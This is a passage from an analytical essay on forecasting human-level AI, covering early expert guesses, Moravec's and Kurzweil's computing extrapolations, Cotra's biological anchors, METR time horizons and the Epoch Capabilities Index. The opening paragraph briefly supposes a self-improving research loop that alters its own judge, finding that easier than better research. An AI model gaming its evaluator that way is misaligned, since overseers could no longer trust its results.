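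Extending a loop to the language model itself would be expensive, because testing a change to a large model can mean training one. It would also require good judgement about which experiments deserve the computing power. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, note that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly neglect the earlier stage of choosing experiments. They cite one experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. A model that made such predictions reliably could take over the role that Lenat played each morning. The loop would then need a safeguard like his protected code, because if it can alter its own judge, doing so may be easier than doing better research.

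## Forecast dates for human-level AI and the extrapolation of computing power

Programs built to improve themselves stalled where they needed human judgement, so runaway improvement may not begin until a machine can exercise that judgement itself. People have predicted dates for human-level AI since the 1950s. Most of the early dates were guesses, but later forecasters calculated theirs from the expected fall in the price of computing power. The price has fallen roughly as they expected.

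### The collected guesses

The earliest known survey is from 1972. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the participants as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. They chose among five periods for the arrival of human-level AI. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives the counts for the 63 who answered: nobody chose 5 years, one person chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years, and 26 chose more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, which pointed to 2022.

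The forecasts that people chose to publish were bolder. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median expert's answer if the forecast combined several opinions. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or a superhuman kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

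Gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Of the 95 forecasts, 34 put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, which was the most common answer. Fifteen forecasts had already failed, and these had also tended to put it roughly that far ahead. The forecasts fit poorly with the theory that people expect AI just in time to save their own lives, since only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

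Armstrong and Sotala also mistakenly reported that experts' forecasts could not be distinguished from non-experts' forecasts. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that their spreadsheet had no column for expertise. They had misread a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. As a result, I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks each counted as an expert in some rows and a non-expert in others. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title.

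When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again by profession, 54% of those from researchers working specifically on general AI were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those from other AI researchers. The samples are very small. If the difference is real, the specialists may know more, or they may have chosen their work because they already expected it to succeed soon.

The database is also a poor sample of opinion. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of its forecasts came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Grace notes in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that it contains only eleven other forecasts from before 1980, compared with 63 answers to the 1972 survey. People who expect human-level AI to take two hundred years also have little reason to publish a forecast. The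 field's reputation for wild early optimism therefore rests on a few people, though they were prominent.

### Two famous quotations

In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as flexible manual work and some kinds of problem solving. But people can have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them, so this is only a weak defense of the forecast. Although Simon was predicting that people would still have work in 1980, his technical claim about what machines could do by then was wrong.

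In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky of MIT as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The machine would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months and soon have incalculable powers. This is the runaway-intelligence argument with a specific forecast date, but there is reason to doubt the quotation. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. The reporter also misspelled the name of the robot his article was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". Minsky was still optimistic, and in 1967 he had written that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

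Muehlhauser places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. A second wave in the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. Few experts then expected human-level AI soon. The database contains only three individual forecasts from 1971 to 1992, and all three extrapolated computing power until it matched the brain's.

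### Moravec's retina

Moravec made two of those three forecasts. As a student working on computer vision in the early 1970s, he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow for it. John McCarthy, his adviser, thought that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed new theories. Moravec set out to calculate how much faster computers would have to be. The best-known version of his calculation, in his 1998 paper, has four steps.

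1. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS.
4. If the price of computing keeps falling at its current rate, a $1,000 machine will reach that speed in the 2020s.

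In Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he explained how his numbers had changed.

| Period | Operations per second needed | Machine | Expected arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, with a budget like Apollo's | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, with the effort of a weapons laboratory | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
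| 1990s | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

His estimate of the brain's power rose a hundredfold, which adds only ten years to the forecast if computers double in speed every 18 months. His assumption about price mattered more. In 1998 the fastest supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of a hundred of his target. Waiting for the price to fall from $20 million to $1,000 adds another 21 years at the same rate.

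Moravec thought the wait was necessary because nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one person when millions of people were available. Yet in the same paper he explained that a large computer could train a program once, and cheap machines could then run copies of it. A company that sells copies to millions of customers can afford a very expensive training computer, and AI companies have since spent far more than $20 million on theirs.

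He also used robot vision to argue that ability would follow once the hardware arrived. There, 1 MIPS was enough to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a more complex patch of grey, and 100 MIPS to follow a road. AI researchers had been stuck with about 1 MIPS from the 1950s until around 1990, which he thought explained much of their slow progress. This is reasonable evidence that too little computing power can hold a field back, but much weaker evidence that enough will produce a mind, since his examples ended at 10,000 MIPS, a ten-thousandth of his estimate for the brain.

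Moravec also checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, whose speed at chess he put at about a thirtieth of the brain's. He found it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so the near-equal match seemed to support the estimate. But he had no independent measure of that fraction, and a tenth or a thousandth would have sounded just as plausible.

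Hardware with the computing power Moravec equated with a human brain arrived early, but human-level AI did not come with it. In a companion study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser (2016) cites a 2015 estimate that a computer this powerful cost about $3 an hour to use. Graphics cards that cost roughly $1,000 can now do more than 100 trillion simple operations per second, though these operations are less flexible than the instructions Moravec was counting. Muehlhauser remarked that computers had probably matched a honeybee's brain for quite a while, but nobody could build a tiny robot that survived in the wild as a bee does.

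Moravec expected human-level AI to arrive later than the hardware it needed. In *Rise of the Robots* he wrote that robots with computers of this power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after he expected the hardware to become cheap. He could read the hardware date off his graph, but the extra time he allowed for writing the programs was a judgement, much like the guesses he was trying to replace.

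Moravec's graph also showed something close to a runaway. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He noted that engineers were using computers to automate more and more of computer design, and that the time between generations had fallen from two years to less than nine months. He saw hints of further acceleration in the curve. This is the loop in Solomonoff's example, except that people still did most of the engineering. The doubling time did not keep shrinking, and since the mid-2000s the price of computation has taken two years or more to halve. Faster computers helped engineers design faster ones, but the problems became harder more quickly than the tools improved.

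### Kurzweil's 2029

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had worked on speech and text recognition, used the same method in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 20 million billion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's figure. If computing power doubles every year, a 200-fold increase takes less than eight years, so the two men could expect similar dates despite their very different estimates of the brain's computing power.

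Kurzweil's best-known forecast is that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Like Moravec, he uses the price curve to date the hardware and his own judgement to estimate how many more years are needed after that. Language models can already pass for people in short conversations, so the forecast may come true on time or early. But a machine could pass the test without being able to do everything a person can.

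Kurzweil justified the curve with a "Law of Accelerating Returns", which was supposed to govern biological evolution as well as technology. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, tested it by imagining that history had gone differently. A meteor could have delayed the evolution of complex life by millions of years, and a worse Black Death could have delayed industry by centuries, so no general law can have fixed those dates. The trend in computing held up better under this test, because Armstrong and his colleagues found it hard to imagine a modern industrial economy lasting fifty years without large exponential gains in computing.

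Armstrong and colleagues also scored Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. Nine volunteers assessed 172 statements in random order, and accepted anything that had come true by 2011. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues considered this record impressive because many of the statements were specific. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 in one review and 127 out of 147 in another. His method seems to have been better than his judgement of its results, which is a reason to trust his curves more than the conclusions he draws from them.

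### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of this kind. She asked when somebody could afford to train a program as powerful as the brain, which takes far more computation than running one on a cheap computer, as Moravec had considered. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

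Cotra's "biological anchors" were estimates of the computation needed to train transformative AI. Most started from the computing power of the human brain and differed in the length of the tasks the AI had to learn from, which ranged from seconds to years. A more extreme anchor was the total computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Cotra weighted and combined the anchors, then projected how fast chips would become cheaper, how much more companies would spend, and how much less computation better algorithms would need. In her model, there was an even chance that training transformative AI would be affordable by 2052.

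*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) compares these projections with later measurements by Epoch AI. The forecast column applies to both Cotra's model and Tom Davidson's 2023 revision of it. The column's middle figure is the total divided by the growth in efficiency.

| Yearly growth | Forecast | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Computation used in training | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
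| Both together | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Cotra and Davidson forecast spending and chip prices fairly closely but left out the length of training runs, which also grew. Their largest error by far was in forecasting algorithmic progress.

A rough calculation shows how much the growth rate matters. Alexander puts the gap between the models of 2020 and the target at about twelve orders of magnitude, a factor of a trillion. Growth of 3.6-fold a year closes that gap in 22 years, and growth of 10.7-fold in 12. An error of a factor of a thousand in the estimate for the brain would move the date by only five years at the slower rate and three at the faster. Cotra's median was later than this calculation suggests because she expected the growth in spending to slow.

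Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of nearly 70% a year. She lowered that rate to about 30% because researchers can tune a program for one simple benchmark more easily than they can make progress towards transformative AI. The argument was sensible, but the adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where researchers have not yet used up the easy gains.

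Davidson's revision added AI's contribution to its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox corrected the model's growth rates using Epoch AI's figures, which moved the median to 2030. The correction shifted the median by 13 years, compared with 10 years for adding the feedback on which the runaway argument depends.

Alexander concludes that the method was sound but one bad estimate spoiled the result. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the hard part was estimating how much computation human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Nobody can settle that until someone builds such a machine. The successful forecasts were all about inputs, so they did not test the estimate of required computation. Forecasters can extrapolate growth in effective computation to predict when it will reach a given level, but the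 claim that human-level ability begins at that level still rests on an analogy with the brain.

Cotra has since moved her dates earlier. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. She had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI, thought that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. In early 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts she had made that January about software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Some later forecasters have dropped the comparison with the brain. The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizons, which at least measure what AI systems can do, to estimate the computation required.

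### Surveys and scored milestones

Researchers have continued to survey experts as these models have developed. They define the milestone in different ways, but most definitions describe something close to human-level AI. In the 2016 survey and its successors, researchers asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Survey | Median date | Years ahead |
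|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists, 1972 | 2022 | 50 |
| Most-cited AI researchers, published 2014 | 2050 | 36 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Machine learning researchers, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The 13-year change between 2022 and 2023 is large, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. The 2016 survey also included a nearly identical question about when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 2138 instead of 2061. Sarma and colleagues report that the answer to the occupation question was still 2116 in 2023. Most of these researchers had probably never worked out a date before being asked. Muehlhauser also suspects that Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates influenced many of the experts, so the surveys may be less independent of the hardware forecasts than they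 appear.

Forecasts of smaller achievements are easier to score. Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the medians for 32 milestones in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The table shows some of them, with the last two results updated.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Forecast in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
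| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Write a high school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | By 2026 |
| Prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

By mid-2023, the experts surveyed in 2016 looked well calibrated, having predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The experts surveyed in 2022 had predicted nine too late and none too early, and had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. Several had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT achieved five more within about three months, although the experts had expected them to take four to ten years.

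Alexander suspects that people answer such questions by how hard a task sounds, and that they give a moderately hard task five to ten years whenever they are asked. That answer happened to be right in 2016 but was badly wrong by 2022. The typical forecast date moved three years later in the six years between the surveys, about halfway between staying fixed and always staying the same distance away. Later progress in mathematics makes even the 2016 experts look worse, since their forecast for theorems was about forty years too late.

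Experienced forecasters did not do much better. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored forecasts on 69 questions from a prize tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. The combined forecasts only narrowly beat chance. They underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power. The overestimate of computing power seems to conflict with Epoch AI's figures, but some of the questions were about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and are a poor guide to the computing power used for AI training.

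### What failed forecasts say about new ones

One response to this record is to discount every new date. Armstrong and Sotala argue that forecasting human-level AI has nearly all the features of tasks that experts do badly. It concerns a unique event, and nobody finds out for decades whether they were right. Muehlhauser noticed in 2016 that the median forecast had moved about a year later with every year that passed. He suggested that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems to need a clear plan and anything later seems overconfident. If current forecasters are doing the same, their dates provide very little evidence about when human-level AI will arrive.

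The opposite response is that early failures are weak evidence against the latest forecast. Suppose that people always expect a technology in 20 years and that it arrives in 2040. Every forecast made before 2020 fails, and then the one made in 2020 comes true. We would see a long run of failures before any invention that people had hoped for too early. For the same reason, the similarity between failed and current forecasts is weak evidence against the current ones. A forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, which excluded forecasts for 2030.

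The forecast dates have also stopped moving later. In surveys of machine learning researchers, the median forecast fell from 45 years away in 2016 to 24 years away in 2023, a drop of 21 years in a seven-year period. Since 2020, most of the errors in scored forecasts of what AI can do have been predictions that were too late rather than too early.

Both responses seem partly right, because some forecasting methods have done better than others. Unaided guesses have done badly, first by being too early and more recently by being too late. Extrapolations of computing power have predicted computing power well, but each forecaster then had to decide what the computers would be able to do. Confidence in a new forecast should match the record of its weakest step, which for most dates is still a judgement. For instance, Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 does not follow from a graph,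 and neither does the chance of around 6% that Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave it.

The record therefore supports wide ranges. In 2016 Muehlhauser gave 70% odds that human-level AI would arrive in 10 to 120 years, between 2026 and 2136. Progress since then favours the early part of that range, but its width accurately reflected how little anyone knew. Alexander warns that people often accept such uncertainty in only one direction, and conclude that AI must be far away because the forecasts are unreliable. The failed forecasts of Simon and Good encourage that conclusion, but the experts who didn't expect publishable theorems until 2066 were unreliable too.

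## Measured capability trends, 2019 to 2026

Forecasters who extrapolated computing power still had to guess what the computers could do. Since 2025 they have also had measures of what AI systems can do, mainly METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both have risen so regularly that people project them forward, and some of the projections can now be checked against newer models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

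Most benchmarks have a maximum score, and good models soon come close to it. METR wanted a scale without a maximum, so Kwa and colleagues built one based on the length of the tasks a model can complete.

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with results that a computer can mark.
2. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, in more than 800 sessions totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded.
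3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times.
4. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve relating its success rate to the length of the task.

The shortest tasks take a person a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Looking up a fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

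The curve has the form

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes people time t. The logistic function σ converts any number into a probability, and it converts zero into 50%. When t equals h the bracket is zero, so h is the model's 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes. Its odds of success are even on one-hour tasks and four to one on 12-minute tasks. Each fivefold increase in task length divides the odds by four, so on five-hour tasks they are one to four, a 20% chance.

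In the original data, the 80% horizons were one-sixth to one-quarter as long as the 50% horizons, but both doubled about every seven months. Ord pointed out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that models would therefore reach 80% reliability on a task about 14 months after reaching 50%. The gap can be much wider for a single model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for that model and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

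A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; AI agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so a model's chance of success on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. According to METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

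### The projection of March 2025

Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. METR found that an exponential fitted these results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. Kwa and colleagues extended the exponential and projected that the horizon would pass one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

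METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete may have fallen to four months in 2024. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the enlarged test, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

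The table projects seven-month and four-month doubling times forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour time horizon and compares the results with later models. The first three measurements come from METR's January estimates. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

| Model | Release | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured 50% horizon (95% interval) |
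|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 hours | 1.3 hours | 2.0 hours (1.2 to 3.4) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 3.6 hours (2.0 to 8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | 12 hours (5 to 66) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3.8 hours | 10 hours | At least 16 hours (8.5 to 55) |

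The seven-month line falls below the measured interval for all five models. The four-month line passes through all five intervals, but below every central estimate. These five matches are not independent, because the measurement errors tend to go in the same direction. If METR chose tasks that suit AI, for example, it would overestimate every model's horizon.

The one-month milestone now looks likely to come earlier. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, so the milestone would arrive in the spring of 2028 at the original rate, in June 2027 at 131 days per doubling, and in February 2027 at 89 days. Extrapolation in 2025 got the direction and exponential shape right but was weaker on the doubling time, where a difference of a few months soon mattered more than everything else.

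METR's tests have also become less able to measure the strongest models. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, its horizon depends on a few very long ones. People had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other 26 lengths are estimates. METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks, so Mythos Preview had reached the limit of what they could reliably measure. The interval from 8.5 to 55 hours covers 2.7 doublings, or eight months of progress at the fastest rate.

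In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published a successor to the test in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the successor includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### What an hour on the scale means

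How long a task takes depends on who does it. METR's testers were experienced but, like new employees or freelancers, did not know the projects they worked on. On a small set of jobs from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. An AI with a one-hour horizon might therefore replace only three to twelve minutes of a maintainer's time.

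A constant error of this kind changes the height of the line but not its slope. If every measured horizon were ten times too long, the true trend would reach any level 3.3 doublings later. That delay is almost two years at the original rate, but less than ten months at 89 days per doubling.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the problems are much worse. He objects that the human testers were a small, biased sample and that the tasks are artificial. They are marked automatically, involve no other people or AI agents, seldom require careful use of a scarce resource, and rarely penalise mistakes. He concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the graph about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

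The criticism of the tasks is fair, and METR had already made most of it. But Kwa and colleagues also scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found exponential trends in other fields too, though the horizons varied widely in length, and it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Witkin's objections are therefore a stronger reason to distrust the measured hours than to distrust their growth.

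Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. They found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises fairly evenly. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

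This does not explain away the recent speed-up. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in 2023, and its successors then crossed the easy stretch, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it with a horizon of one hour. From there to the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled about every 97 days, entirely in the range where doublings are hard. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

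Companies have begun to publish comparable figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a rise between March and October 2026 in the estimated share of research tasks that AI agents completed on their own.

| Human time needed | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Fitting a curve of METR's type to the middle of these ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below the 16 hours of Mythos Preview in April. Much of the difference may come from whose time is measured, since a researcher at OpenAI knows the company's code and a contractor does not. The kind of work also matters. Agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run finished models.

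The growth was also slower, with a doubling time of about five months. This calculation is too rough to settle the matter, but it agrees with Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, which argues that AI's performance on real work is falling further behind projections of METR's line. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks that favor tasks with a clear right answer. Performance on real work at OpenAI was still improving exponentially, or close to it, so his evidence supports a longer doubling time better than a plateau.

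### An S-curve through the same data

Some people did predict a plateau. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February 2026 that METR's data fit a levelling S-curve at least as well as an exponential. Their curve was

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

where h is a model's 50% horizon, d is its release date, γ is the ceiling, and the two δs set the curve's steepness and timing. They used 15 leading models, the last of them GPT-5.1-Codex-Max from 19 November 2025. The best fit put the inflection point, where growth in hours per year stops rising and begins to fall, at 6 June 2025. On this reading the slowdown had started eight months before they wrote.

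Such a curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, the leading models on either side of that date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the implied ceiling was between three and four hours.

Newer models exceeded the curve's ceiling almost immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released five days after the last model in the data, reached 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview later reached 12 hours and at least 16 hours. Even the lower bounds of their intervals, 5 and 8.5 hours, are above the ceiling, so the forecast failed. Ge and colleagues wanted to show that such extrapolations are fragile, and the failure of their own curve supports that. They had said that they did not mean it as a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

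The way they fitted the curve helps explain the failure. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing a 2025 model's horizon by 30 minutes added 900 to the total, while missing GPT-2's two-second horizon by a factor of ten added less than 0.1. The result therefore depended almost entirely on the models of 2024 and 2025, whose horizons in minutes had risen along a nearly straight line, much like the middle of an S-curve. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model.

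Ge and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 27 for their curve and 340 for METR's exponential, but they had fitted only their own curve to minimise that error. They also measured the error on the same models used for fitting, and a curve that fits those models closely can still predict the next one badly.

METR does not fit S-curves because the early part of an S-curve is almost the same as an exponential. A curve at 5% of its ceiling is only 5% below the exponential it started on, and the measured horizons are uncertain by a factor of two or more. The data therefore could not show a ceiling at twenty times the horizon of today's best model, even if there were one. For the same reason, METR's good exponential fit does not rule out a plateau a few years away.

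Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which a system's capability is the product of two S-curves. One represents the basic language model, and the other represents reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps, which companies began to train explicitly starting with OpenAI's o1 in September 2024. In this model, the basic ability passes its inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning then drives growth until its own inflection point in June 2026. When several such technologies arrive at regular intervals, their product can look like one long exponential, but the growth lasts only as long as people keep inventing new ones.

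METR's horizons can't properly test this second version, because the original tasks ran out a month before the predicted turning point. The Epoch index and METR's November update both show that capability has kept rising since June, but an S-curve also rises for some time after its inflection. The general idea fits computer chess, where anyone who extended the ratings trend was in effect assuming that faster chips and new search methods would keep arriving, and for sixty years they did.

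### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons come from one set of tasks, mostly about software, while the Epoch Capabilities Index draws on many benchmarks. To combine them, Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It then finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests together. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, otherwise a single C could not describe a model well.

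For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an α of 0.1, models with capabilities of 136, 150, 164 and 178 would score about 20%, 50%, 80% and 94%. The last 14-point gain in capability raises the score much less than the one before it because the score is approaching 100%. Harder benchmarks can still measure the difference, so the index can keep rising after individual tests have stopped being useful.

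The units of Epoch AI's scale have no natural meaning. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and any other pair of numbers would have worked equally well. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's figures are easy to interpret because METR ties its scale to human working time, while Epoch AI gives up that link to combine many kinds of test.

In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Two months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly equalled the new record about a week afterwards. (Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the index, whose scores are not directly comparable.)

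Starting from GPT-5's 150 points in August 2025, a rise of 14 points a year would reach between 167 and 168 in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points higher, which put it between five and six months ahead of the trend. The projection was fairly accurate but, like METR's, too low. Two models released within days of each other are not enough to tell whether the index has begun to rise faster or has only made a one-time jump.

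### How often long trends jump

A sudden jump in progress would make an extrapolation wrong, just as a plateau would. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for jumps in nearly forty historical technology trends, from the size of ships to the strength of explosives. It measured each jump by how many years of progress, at the earlier rate, arrived at once. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress by at least one measure. Another 53 were smaller or less certain.

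Large jumps therefore happen, but rarely. Even if each trend covered only fifty years, and many cover far more, ten large jumps in about two thousand combined years of observations would mean one every two hundred years for a typical trend. The true rate is probably even lower, because AI Impacts included many of the trends after someone had suggested that they contained a jump. For the next year or two, steady progress is usually a better forecast than a jump.

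Some of the jumps had an obvious physical cause. Nuclear weapons released so much more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives that they were thousands of years ahead of the trend. Others came from a technology that was improving gradually. The non-stop Atlantic flight of 1919 was more than a century ahead of the trend in crossing times, which until then had been set by ships. Aeroplanes had already been getting better, but this did not affect the record until one could cross the whole ocean.

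### Thirty-two problems in six months

Mathematics in 2026 is a similar case. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Thirty-two of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four.

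At 14 points a year, the Epoch index rises seven points in six months. Even at the faster pace suggested by the latest models, it would rise only nine or ten. Nobody could have predicted from the index alone that a third of the best-known open problems would be solved in these six months.

A steady rise in ability can have this effect if the problems are similarly difficult for AI. In a hypothetical example, 100 problems have difficulties spread in a bell curve around 175 on the Epoch scale, with two thirds of them within five points of 175. A model solves every problem whose difficulty is below its score, and the best model gains 14 points a year.

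| Months elapsed | Best model's score | Problems solved so far | Solved in the last six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| 12 | 174 | 42 | 37 |
| 18 | 181 | 88 | 46 |

The numbers are invented, and real problems do not come with difficulty scores. In this example, the index rises by the same amount in every row, while the number of new solutions rises from 5 to 37. Problems that people have failed to solve for decades may well be similar in difficulty, since mathematicians have already solved the easy ones.

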